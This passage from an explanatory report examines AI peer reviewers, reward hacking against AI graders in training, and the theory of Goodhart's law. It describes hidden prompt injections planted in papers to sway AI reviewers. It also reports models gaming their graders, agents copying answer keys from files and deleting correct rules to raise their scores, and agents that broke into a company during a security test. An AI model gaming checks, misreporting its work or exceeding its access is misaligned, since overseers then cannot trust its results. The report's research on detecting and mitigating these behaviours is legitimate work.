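Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who led ICML's effort, calls hidden prompts "viable and feasible". He says that researchers overwhelmingly supported the strategy because they were tired of reviewers who paste in AI-generated reviews. Shah is defending his own project and cites no survey, but ICML caught hundreds of reviewers this way, which shows that the method can work at a large conference.

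Auer objects that a trap "that presumes bad faith" damages the relationship between reviewers and organizers. He would rather discuss how reviewers should use AI than prohibit it. His objection is weaker against ICML, where reviewers who strongly preferred the permissive policy did not have to work under the ban. Authors had trusted the reviewers who accepted the ban to follow it, so those who broke it damaged trust first. The objection has more force against NeurIPS, where the ban was the general rule and innocent authors came under suspicion.

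Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks both sides are arguing about the wrong thing. In argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, he points out that ICML received over 33,000 submissions and calls the papers it accepts a "random subset". He argues that conferences keep responding to the load with more rules, which make reviewing more mechanical and so better suited to a language model. He expects that next year reviewers will check papers for hidden text before uploading them.

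Recht offers no evidence in the essay that acceptance is random, and if it were, it would hardly matter who wrote the reviews. He is more convincing about evasion, since the ICML organizers themselves say their trap is easy to get around. His argument also helps explain why people who volunteered to review would have AI do it for them. But it doesn't settle what a conference should do this year about a reviewer who has broken a promise.

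### An official AI review for every paper

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. It needed a committee of over 28,000 people, nearly three times the previous size. AAAI itself ran an AI reviewer alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system took less than a day to review all 22,977 papers that reached full review, for under a dollar each. OpenAI donated the computing credits.

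The reviewer was GPT-5. It received each paper as a PDF and as text produced by a separate program, because the model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF. It then examined the paper in five stages:

- *Story*: whether the evidence supports the paper's main claims about the problem and its contribution.
- *Presentation*: whether a researcher could follow it easily.
- *Evaluations*: whether the experiments and comparisons are adequate.
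- *Correctness*: whether the equations, proofs and algorithms hold up.
- *Significance*: how the work compares with published research.

The model could run code during the evaluations and correctness stages and search the web during the significance stage. After the five stages, it wrote a draft, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it.

The AI review was clearly labeled, contained no score or recommendation, and did not replace any human reviewers. Each paper also had at least two human reviews in the first phase. Leaving out the score removes the easiest target for an attack, such as a hidden instruction to raise the rating. It also avoids the leniency of AI ratings. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 accepted nearly two thirds of 137 papers submitted to a 2017 conference that had accepted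 fewer than a quarter. Four older OpenAI models accepted almost all of them.

A hidden instruction could still soften the AI review or remove criticism from it, and the human committee members who made the decisions read that review. Biswas and colleagues kept their exact prompts secret to make such attacks harder. Secrecy helps against an author who wants to imitate the prompt's layout or tune a paper to it, but the hidden instructions in earlier experiments often worked without knowledge of the prompt. White text probably reached the model, because OpenAI's system reads both the text stored in a PDF and an image of each page.

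The other safeguards dealt with different problems. A second model checked the finished reviews for offensive language, signs of bias, missing sections and clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected the reviews it flagged. That model had no access to the papers, so it could not have detected that a review had left out a serious flaw. The researchers also checked 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews and found only one error, a real paper listed under the wrong venue.

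Biswas and colleagues first evaluated the reviews by surveying authors and committee members, who returned 5,834 questionnaires about individual AI or human reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.48 higher for thoroughness. Respondents also thought that AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and overemphasized minor issues more. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Only 14% of the committee members who responded said that an AI review had changed their view of a paper, which limits the harm a manipulated review could have done.

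The survey was voluntary, and its answers show how good the reviews seemed to the people who responded. For the second, more direct evaluation, the researchers had a language model plant 783 errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference, and another AI grader judged whether the reviews found them. The full system found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for GPT-5 with a single prompt. It did best on correctness (76%) and worst on significance (45%). Not all the planted errors were serious, though. Two people who examined a sample of 35 agreed on only 22 as errors that a reviewer should point out.

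Neither evaluation included an author who was trying to influence the AI reviewer. The researchers did not try to hide the planted errors, and they do not report testing the system with hidden instructions or with papers reworded to get a better review. Some survey respondents worried that authors would start to write for the AI's preferences instead of improving their science.

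## What does a model learn when it is trained on an AI grader's score?

Developers use AI graders to train language models on tasks that a simple program can't mark, such as giving health advice. Training makes a model produce more of whatever the grader scores highly, including answers the grader overrates. The model can therefore end up gaming its grader without anyone intending it, unlike an author who deliberately games an AI reviewer. A model is reward hacking when it earns a higher score in training by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task.

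### How a grader's mistake becomes a habit

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. Many recent experiments with AI graders use a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight.
2. The grader scores each answer, for example 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong".
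3. A program compares each score with the average of the group.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

The weight of an answer in this adjustment is its advantage:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the answer's score, m is the group's average and s is the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the grader accepts one answer out of eight, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six out of eight, each of the six has an advantage of about 0.5.

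The calculation uses only the scores, so an answer that the grader wrongly accepts counts as much as one that solves the problem. If a model happens to write an empty opening phrase instead of a solution and the grader accepts it, the update makes such phrases slightly more likely. The model then writes more of them, the grader accepts more, and later updates make them more likely still. The model that Zhao and colleagues were training came to write little except stock openings in this way.

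### Rising scores and falling quality

Training on an imperfect score often helps at first and does harm later. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the turning point in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, a grader trained to output a single number, as the measure of true quality. They had it compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on the results to serve as proxies. As they optimized a language model against a proxy, the score from the proxy kept rising, while the score from the large model rose and then fell.

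The curves fit simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before training. In the simplest method, the proxy picks the best of n answers, and the gain in true score is

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α is the gain per unit of movement at the start and β is the rate at which errors eat into it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back where it started when d reaches 10. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log d in place of the d inside the brackets. The researchers worked out the first formula from data up to n = 1,000, then checked it successfully at n = 60,000.

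Normally distributed errors that are independent of quality would slow the true score's rise but not reverse it. So either very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution, or the fall had a cause besides the regressional kind of Goodhart's law.

The formulas predict how much quality a model will lose by exploiting a proxy, but not which of the proxy's errors it will exploit. They also take the proxy as given. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier work often does this and does not address how far the preference data behind the proxy allows a model to move.

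### Which flaw does a model find first?

A grader may have dozens of flaws, and a model in training can only exploit one that it stumbles on. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, combined these two facts in a single number, the flaw's exposure:

exposure = N × p × a

N is the number of answers the model writes in each training step, p is the share of them that use the flaw, and a is the share of those that the grader accepts. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewards per step that go to answers that use the flaw.

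In an invented example, a model writes 256 responses per training step. In 2% of them, it merely claims that its answer is right, and the grader accepts 61% of these. In another 1%, it writes an explanation without an answer, and the grader accepts 90% of these.

- Bare claims: 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 ≈ 3.1 rewarded answers a step
- Empty explanations: 256 × 0.01 × 0.90 ≈ 2.3 rewarded answers a step

The model will probably learn to make bare claims before it learns to give empty explanations, even though empty explanations fool this grader more reliably. Someone who tested only the grader would have expected the model to learn empty explanations first.

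Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, using mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Each grader saw the correct answer and judged whether the model's answer matched it. Before training, the researchers measured how often the model produced each of 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as lone symbols, gibberish and bare claims of correctness, and how often each grader accepted each kind.

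Only 19 of the 174,760 answers the model produced on its own fell into any of the 14 kinds of worthless answer, so the researchers trained the model to produce them. They first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter with worthless ones. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The shares rotated across three versions of the model, so that a kind that was rare in one was common in another.

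The main experiment had 36 training runs. Twenty-four covered every combination of four graders, the three versions of the model, and easy or hard problems. Nine more used three other graders on hard problems, and three used a model with nothing planted. The researchers counted a flaw as exploited once wrong answers of that kind that the grader accepted had risen by at least five percentage points, as a share of the model's test answers, in two tests in a row.

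By this standard, the model exploited its grader in 12 of the 36 runs. The flaw with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the flaw the grader accepted most often came first in only six. In five of the 12 runs, the first flaw was neither the one the model produced most often nor the one the grader accepted most often.

Ten further runs tested predictions the researchers had recorded before training. Six used models with only two planted flaws, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. In the other four, a rule blocked one flaw, as a developer might do after discovering it.

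| Runs | With exploitation | First flaw named by exposure | By acceptance rate alone | By how often the model produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 12 of 36 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Two planted flaws | 6 of 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| One flaw blocked | 4 of 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The last two rows make the single factors look weaker than they are, because the researchers chose those runs to make the predictions disagree. The first row is a fairer comparison. The acceptance rate also predicted fairly well whether a model would exploit a flaw at all, and exposure predicted this only slightly better.

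Exposure also helps predict how soon a flaw will take hold, and doubling it roughly halves the time. By the researchers' fitted line, the bare claims in the invented example would take hold after about 87 steps, and the empty explanations would after about 119 if they were the only flaw. The real times could easily be half or nearly double these estimates. In the main runs, no flaw with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps.

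The first flaw doesn't always last. Once most of a group's answers contain it, the group's average score approaches the rate at which the grader accepts that flaw, so the flaw no longer gives an answer an advantage. Another flaw that the grader accepts more often can then replace it, provided the model still produces that second flaw. This happened in three of the six runs with two planted flaws. In the example, the empty explanations might eventually replace the bare claims.

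### Hard problems and an accurate grader

All the exploitation in the main experiment happened on hard problems, which the untrained model solved once or twice in eight attempts. Early in training, the graders accepted about a fifth of all answers to these problems, so an accepted cheat usually scored higher than most of its group and had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, the graders accepted nearly two thirds of answers, mostly honest ones, and an accepted cheat had an advantage of only 0.7 to 0.8. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which may account for part of the difference.

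Developers have the most to gain from training a model on problems it can't yet solve, but those are also the problems on which cheating raises its score the most.

One comparison in the study also counts against choosing a grader by its accuracy. A grader called R1-Distill-Verifier correctly judged 97.9% of ordinary answers from the model being trained, compared with 93.3% for the model the grader was built from. Yet in training on hard problems, the model being trained exploited the more accurate grader in all three runs and the other grader in only one. The more accurate grader accepted a single punctuation mark as the correct answer to 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

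The model exploited the more accurate grader in all three runs and the less accurate grader in one of three. With so few runs, this gap could be due to chance. If the two graders were equally easy to exploit, four exploited runs out of six would include all three of the more accurate grader's runs one time in five. The exposure figures make chance a less likely explanation, because for the less accurate grader, exposure passed 1.92 only in the run where the model exploited it.

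Blocking known flaws one at a time helped little. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw that the model had exploited first in an earlier run, it learned to exploit another only 10 or 20 steps later than it had learned the first. Using a grader with few flaws worked much better. The small grader xVerify accepted each of the 14 kinds on at most 0.4% of problems, and the model never exploited it.

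### What happens when nobody plants a flaw

Lyu and colleagues found no exploitation in the three runs without planted flaws. This doesn't show that reward hacking occurs only when experimenters plant flaws, because their detectors covered only the 14 known kinds of worthless answer, and their graders could check each answer against the correct one. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, planted no flaws and gave the graders no correct answers. The models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, were trained on primary-school word problems.

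These are the results for the larger model after 150 steps, on 200 problems that it had not practised:

| Source of the reward | Answers the grader accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Correct answers, no AI grader | – | 61% → 65% |

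The last row is a control with the same training recipe. On a larger test of 500 problems, the control gained 5.4 percentage points, so the model could have improved. With the AI graders, it mostly got better at having its answers accepted. The smaller model did worse. When it was trained with its smallest grader, the 1B version of OLMo 2, its accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the grader's acceptance rate rose to 100%. The smaller model made no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers, so the graders can be blamed for its drops in accuracy but not for its lack of gains.

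The wrong answers accepted in these runs looked like ordinary solutions. In one of them, every step was right until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Nobody needs to plant such answers, because a weak model often makes mistakes. With the 3B Qwen grader, about half of the larger model's practice answers were wrong at the start, and 36% of wrong answers scored high enough to count as accepted. That is roughly 11 of the 64 answers in each training step, or 17%. Of the flaws that took hold in Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the least exposed started at under 1%. The comparison is rough, because Wang's graders gave graduated scores instead of a yes or no.

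Better graders were exploited less. Within a model family, the larger grader accepted fewer wrong answers by the end of training, though the 7B Qwen grader still accepted about half of them. Wang measured a grader's quality on the same kind of answers that the models later exploited. The accuracy figures for R1-Distill-Verifier, by contrast, did not measure how it graded answers consisting of a single punctuation mark.

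### Training on a rubric

Word problems have a correct answer to compare with, but the true quality of an answer to an open-ended task is much harder to know. For these tasks, developers often give the grader a rubric, a list of criteria in ordinary language. Because true quality is hard to know, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known error to the score. An AI grader marked each answer against the rubric, and a second one added half a point if the answer had a chosen feature. The features were particular words, blessings, self-praise and a fixed layout. In the equation S = Q + E, the researchers knew one part of the error E exactly, and they used the score without the bonus as an estimate of the quality Q.

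Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, was trained on instruction-following and on health questions. In six of the eight combinations of task and feature, the total score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The stall or decline began between steps 68 and 478, depending on the combination.

The model tended to exploit features sooner if they were already more common in good answers. On the instruction-following task, the chosen words were slightly more common in successful answers, and the model began to exploit them at step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and the model didn't begin to exploit it until step 478. There are only six cases, but the pattern makes sense because training on the real task spreads any feature that goes along with success, and a feature has to be fairly common before its bonus can matter. Rarity probably also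 explains why the model never exploited blessings in one task or the fixed layout in the other.

Clean training raised the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that another AI grader scores, the self-praising model from the instruction-following task scored 10.5, two points more than the cleanly trained one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the habits it had learned also earned higher scores from the benchmark's grader. If so, checking a model with a second AI grader can hide the problem.

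### Changes to the training itself

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which subtracts points as the model's answers move away from those it gave before training. This assumes that a grader is most reliable on the kinds of answers people tested it on. The 2022 study found that the penalty had little more effect than stopping training early. It avoided some of the fall in quality but did not improve the best result for a given amount of movement. The experiments with mathematics problems above did not use the penalty, so a more cautious developer may see slower exploitation.

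Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalized something else. The gradient is the direction in which changing the model would raise the score fastest, and its length shows how steeply the score would rise. Their method maximizes

average score − γ × (length of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. This steers the model toward flat regions, where small changes to it barely affect the score. The reasoning is that true quality should change gradually from one answer to a similar one. If a few extra brackets send the score soaring, the grader is probably wrong there.

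They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on primary-school word problems, with a 1.5B model as the grader. It saw the correct answers and gave scores from 1 to 5. The percentages show how many test problems the trained models really solved:

| Training | 0.5B model, AI grader | 1.5B model, AI grader | 1.5B model, rule-based check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
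| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Training on the AI grader's score without a penalty left the larger model almost unable to solve the problems. Ackermann and colleagues saw models trained this way fill their answers with brackets and invented formatting tags. The larger model's figures come from single runs, so another run might not collapse as completely, but the three methods ranked in the same order for the smaller model over three runs. Even with the gradient penalty, the larger model scored eight points lower than it did when trained with a rule-based check.

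The method adds little computing time. In one experiment, it increased the time per update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. The gradient norm may also help detect exploitation, since it rose when the exploitation began.

A grader can also be wrong over a broad, flat region. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could make matters worse there, though they never saw this happen. A general preference for long answers might be such an error, since adding one sentence changes the score only slightly.

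### Blind spots that a jury shares

Graders also score some good work too low, as e-rater did when it marked down essays with subtle transitions. A model in training can learn to avoid whatever the grader underrates. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 training runs with two models, one of 7 billion parameters and one of 8 billion. For each short factual question, the models could give an answer or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

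At its ordinary setting, a grader built on Qwen3.5-9B accepted many wrong answers, and the models trained on its scores learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance therefore made the grader stricter, until it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. After training with the stricter grader, Llama 3.1 8B said "I don't know" when asked for the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, in 98% of the cases where it had previously answered correctly. None of these questions had appeared in training. The model still named the capitals of nearly all present-day states.

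The cause was a few verdicts on questions about former states. The 750 training questions included 12 of these that Llama answered correctly, and the strict grader rejected 11 of those answers. To confirm the cause, the researchers copied another grader's verdicts and changed only the ones on these 12 answers. Llama refused 31% of the new questions about former states when none of the 12 answers were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all were. The models were trained with a KL penalty throughout to keep them close to the original model, but this did not prevent the loss.

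Llama could still name the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused. The usual statistics would not have revealed the problem, because a model trained with random rejections said "I don't know" about as often overall. That model's refusals, however, were not concentrated on one kind of question.

Mistakes about single answers spread much less. When a lenient grader accepted a wrong answer, the model memorized it for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. But when a grader rewarded long answers, the model gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs. This suggests that a grader's error does the most harm when it depends on something the model can recognize in any question or answer, such as its topic or length.

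Having a jury of several graders vote works well when their mistakes are independent, but graders from different companies tend to reject the same right answers. If five graders each wrongly rejected a right answer 20% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, a majority would do so only about 6% of the time. In one set of questions, however, at least two of three other graders agreed with 76% to 88% of one grader's wrongful rejections. A jury of five, with the same strict setting, rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the two models lost 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known.

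The jury's strictness partly explains this. A jury that must reject 65% of answers will reject the ones that most of its members score low, so voting filters out low scores that only one member gives and keeps those that members share.

Yue and Vance got better results without an AI grader. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model, and if at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Models trained this way did about as well on new questions as models trained with real answer keys, and they refused only 9% to 11% of the former-state capital questions. The method fails when a model is confidently wrong, which in one of six tests left it 3.4 points behind training with the answer key. Choosing the threshold also requires some questions with known answers. The method suits short factual questions better than essays or reviews, where no two answers are the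 same.

### Agents that read the answer key

The same pressure can act on a system whose model never changes. In a self-improving agent, one model does a task, an AI grader scores the result, and another model rewrites the first one's instructions to raise the score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such systems, mostly to review contracts.

Some of the agents could open files on the computer where they worked, including earlier test results. They found the expected answers in those files and copied them, scoring 100% on a set of 47 contract cases. After Wahi removed the files and the agents' tools, the same instructions scored 68.1%, or 32 cases. The cheating was discovered because the agents had passed a case that was written incorrectly. To pass it, an agent had to report a harmless full stop as a serious violation, which no honest analysis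 would do.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents worked together for days to trick the test's scorer into accepting cheats.

Other agents in Wahi's systems raised their scores without touching any files. One grader checked whether an agent's explanation matched a human reviewer's, and it was more likely to pass explanations that used certain legal terms. The model that rewrote the agent's instructions added a requirement to begin every explanation with a set paragraph full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent had become no better at finding violations.

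The loop also followed errors unrelated to the AI grader's judgement. A software fault had labeled a contract without its required tax clauses as compliant, so an agent that correctly reported the missing clauses lost points. The model that rewrote the instructions then deleted the rules about tax clauses, which raised the score and left the agent less able to do its job.

Wahi's report covers one group's systems. Each test used between 9 and 100 cases and was usually run only once, so the percentages are imprecise. The report's examples are still useful because the flaws arose in working software and were not planted for study. In the tax example, the grader followed its label exactly.

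## Does a more accurate grader resist gaming better?

A more accurate grader resists gaming better only if it is also more accurate on texts shaped to score highly. Such texts are rare in an ordinary test set, so they hardly affect a grader's average accuracy, but they can make up most of the texts it scores highest. This may explain a result from Huang and colleagues, described by Lyu and colleagues, in which a model in training exploited the more accurate of two graders but not the other.

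### The top scores among 1,000 papers

Suppose an AI grader marks 1,000 papers. Fifty of them contain a trick that gets top marks 90% of the time, and none of those fifty deserves top marks. Of the other 950 papers, 2% deserve top marks and get them. The grader makes no other mistakes.

- Gamed papers with top marks: 50 × 0.90 = 45
- Honest papers with top marks: 950 × 0.02 = 19

The grader is wrong about 45 papers out of 1,000, so it is 95.5% accurate. But all 45 are gamed papers that received top marks. If a prize committee reads only the 64 papers with top marks, the grader will be wrong about 70% of them.

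Suppose a second grader misjudges 100 papers in the middle of the scale, but the trick never works on it. It is only 90% accurate, yet all 19 of its top marks are deserved. The committee should prefer this grader even though its average accuracy is lower.

Improving the first grader helps the committee only if it accepts the trick less often. If it accepted the trick half as often, gamed papers would still outnumber honest ones at the top. For gamed papers to make up only a tenth of the top marks, the grader would have to accept the trick only about 4% of the time. That would greatly change the committee's list but raise average accuracy only from 95.5% to 99.8%.

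*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example for a model in training. The model has three possible outputs, one of which it produces only 2% of the time. Of the two usual outputs, the better one scores higher. The rare output scores highest of all because of a feature unrelated to quality, so training makes it common.

### Picking the highest scores when nobody cheats

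Greater accuracy does help when nobody is gaming the score and the errors are well behaved. Take the equation S = Q + E again, and suppose that quality Q and error E are independent and normally distributed around zero. Quality has a variance of 1 and error a variance of 0.25. The expected quality of a text with score S is then

S × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)) = S × 1 / 1.25 = 0.8 × S

A score of 3 therefore implies an expected quality of 2.4. The 0.6 gap is an example of regressional Goodhart's law. With a more accurate grader, whose error has a variance of 0.05, the same score would imply an expected quality of about 2.9.

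Even here, the score is less useful for ranking the best texts. With an error variance of 0.25, score and quality correlate at 0.89 across all texts, but only at about 0.5 among texts that score above 3. As the cutoff rises, the correlation above it shrinks toward zero, but expected quality keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern "benign".

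They also allow error to depend on quality. If C is the covariance between the two, the factor of 0.8 becomes

(Var(Q) + C) / (Var(Q) + Var(E) + 2C)

C is positive when a grader tends to overrate good texts. If C is 0.2, texts that score 3 have an average quality of 2.2, and if C is −0.2, their average quality is 2.8. Texts with higher scores are still better on average, as long as quality and error are both normally distributed and quality varies more than error.

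### When very large errors are more common

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. The table compares two graders whose errors have the same variance, 0.25. One has normal errors, and the other has heavy-tailed errors that follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Score | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
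|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 0.4 |

Both graders' scores have a correlation of 0.89 with quality, so they would look equally accurate in a test that reported only the correlation. But with the second grader, a text that scores 10 is probably worse than one that scores 3, because texts of extreme quality are so rare that a huge score is more likely to come from a huge error.

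*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* derives a rule of thumb for errors with thick tails. If the score's correlation with quality is 0.99, selecting a group smaller than the top 14% can be counterproductive, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is very cautious, since a text with a score of 3 in the table is well within the top 1% and still very good on average.

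Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove when extreme scores lose all their information. Suppose someone keeps only texts that score above a cutoff and raises the cutoff without limit. The expected quality of the remaining texts falls back to the average of all texts under these conditions:

- Quality and error are independent, and quality has a finite average.
- Error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. When two such errors add up to a very large total, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
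- Quality has a much lighter tail than error. The chance of quality above t, multiplied by t to some power greater than 1, must become negligible compared with the chance of error above t.

If error instead has a sufficiently light tail and is independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit.

It matters a great deal whether the grader's errors are independent of the text's quality. In one of the paper's examples, a grader makes no errors on very good or very bad texts, but makes normally distributed errors that average zero on middling ones. Almost all the highest scores then go to middling texts that the grader overrated by chance, and the expected quality of the top-scoring texts falls back to average.

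In a related result, Kwa and colleagues prove that if a grader's scores are heavy-tailed, a model can raise its score enormously without getting better, even under a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its original behavior. Suppose a model answers as before, except that one answer in 10,000 gets a score of 100,000. This adds about 10 to the average score. The penalty is tiny because, with heavy-tailed scores, such answers were not extremely rare to begin with. The proof does not show that training will find this way of raising the score.

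Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts and found no clear sign of heavy-tailed scores in two open reward models. Yet in OpenAI's 2022 experiments, quality fell as training went on. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality were not independent. Independence is also hard to assume when writers game a grader, because they choose text that increases the error.

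The theorem does not strictly apply to an AI grader that scores from 1 to 10, because the size of its errors is limited. Its top score can still become meaningless, as in the example of the 1,000 papers. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports the same problem in graders that score the steps of a model's reasoning. In one run, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while the share of correct answers fell to 0%.

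### When can a proxy not be hacked at all?

Ideally, a score would be safe to maximize even if it were inexact. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy score hackable if it ranks at least one pair of behaviors in the opposite order from their true quality. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower true quality.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values all three equally. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the robot can never gain reward by cleaning fewer rooms. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

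The robot has only eight options, since it either cleans each room or doesn't. A language model gives each possible answer a probability, and training can adjust these probabilities by any amount. Skalse and colleagues prove that when probabilities can vary this freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behavior exactly as true quality does, apart from trivial cases such as giving everything the same score.

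This is a far stronger condition than ranking individual answers correctly. Suppose answers A, B and C have true qualities of 10, 6 and 0, and a grader ranks them correctly with scores of 10, 4 and 0. A model that always gives answer B has an average quality of 6 and an average score of 4. A model that gives A or C with equal probability has an average quality of 5 and an average score of 5, so the worse model gets the higher average score. Scores would have to rise in a straight line with quality to rule out every such conflict.

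Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". A hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to reward hacking, and the definition counts conflicts that training would never encounter. They suggest considering how likely training is to reach each conflict, roughly as Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure does. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking differently. It starts with a proxy that correlates with true quality in ordinary behavior, and counts only cases where optimizing that proxy leaves true quality lower than it was at the start.

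### What if gaming has a cost?

A grader can tolerate some weaknesses if they are expensive to exploit. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game. A grader publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants, who can then pay to change their applications. Acceptance is worth 2 units more than rejection, so an applicant who would otherwise be rejected makes a change only if it leads to acceptance and costs less than 2.

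One of their examples is a school that uses the number of books in a student's home to predict success. Suppose the school wants students with more than 50 books, each extra book costs 0.1 units, and admission is worth 2 units to a student. If the school requires 50 books, everyone with more than 30 will buy enough to get in. If it requires 70, only those with more than 50 will do so, and the school admits the students it wanted. But students with 51 to 69 books then have to buy more to get a place they already deserved.

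Hardt and colleagues prove that a threshold rule of this kind is best whenever each version of an application has its own price and a change costs at most the difference in price. They tested such a rule on 7,076 posts from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. The rule took into account that spammers lose money if they remove a link from a post but can change its word count cheaply. It beat a standard classifier once there was even a little gaming, although the researchers had deliberately given it somewhat inaccurate cost estimates.

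Some of the model's assumptions fit AI graders poorly. The school can set any threshold, whereas the people who run an AI grader don't know everything it accepts and can't simply require more of one feature. Hardt and colleagues also assume that the school knows how much money or effort each change takes.

The biggest problem is that tricks against AI graders can take almost no effort to use. Likewise, no threshold would help the school if books were free. A trick that works on many texts takes effort to find once, and after that anyone can copy it. If 500 of the 1,000 papers used the trick, 450 gamed papers and only 10 honest ones would get top marks. If all 1,000 used it, about 900 would get top marks regardless of merit.

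Switching to another grader may not help either. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated verification, the errors of nine leading AI graders overlap so much that together they provide only about two independent votes. A trick that works on one of them may well work on most of the others.

Penalties can deter some gaming. For example, ICML's threat to reject all of an author's papers makes it risky to hide an instruction in one, but an author who rewords an abstract to please an AI reviewer faces no such risk.

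### When does a score encourage real work?

In Hardt and colleagues' model, every change is gaming, but some changes are real improvements, as when a student studies to pass an exam or an author adds a missing experiment. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a scoring rule can make people choose real work over gaming. In their model, people divide a limited amount of effort among several actions, and the evaluator sees only the results.

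The paper's main example is a student graded on a test and homework. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test score, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework score. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each. Cheating or copying raises either score alone faster, but raising both by 2 points that way takes 80 minutes, compared with 60 minutes of studying.

Studying is therefore the student's best choice as long as the teacher lets neither score count for more than two thirds of the grade, assuming that points add up evenly. If each score counts for half, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If the test counts for 90%, an hour of cheating on it adds 2.7 points, so the student will cheat.

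The general condition depends on κ (kappa), the least total effort, divided among any actions, that matches one unit of the desired effort on every result the evaluator sees. κ is never above 1, because one unit of the desired effort matches itself.

- If κ is 1, some scoring rule makes people put all their effort into the desired action, and a simple weighted sum is enough.
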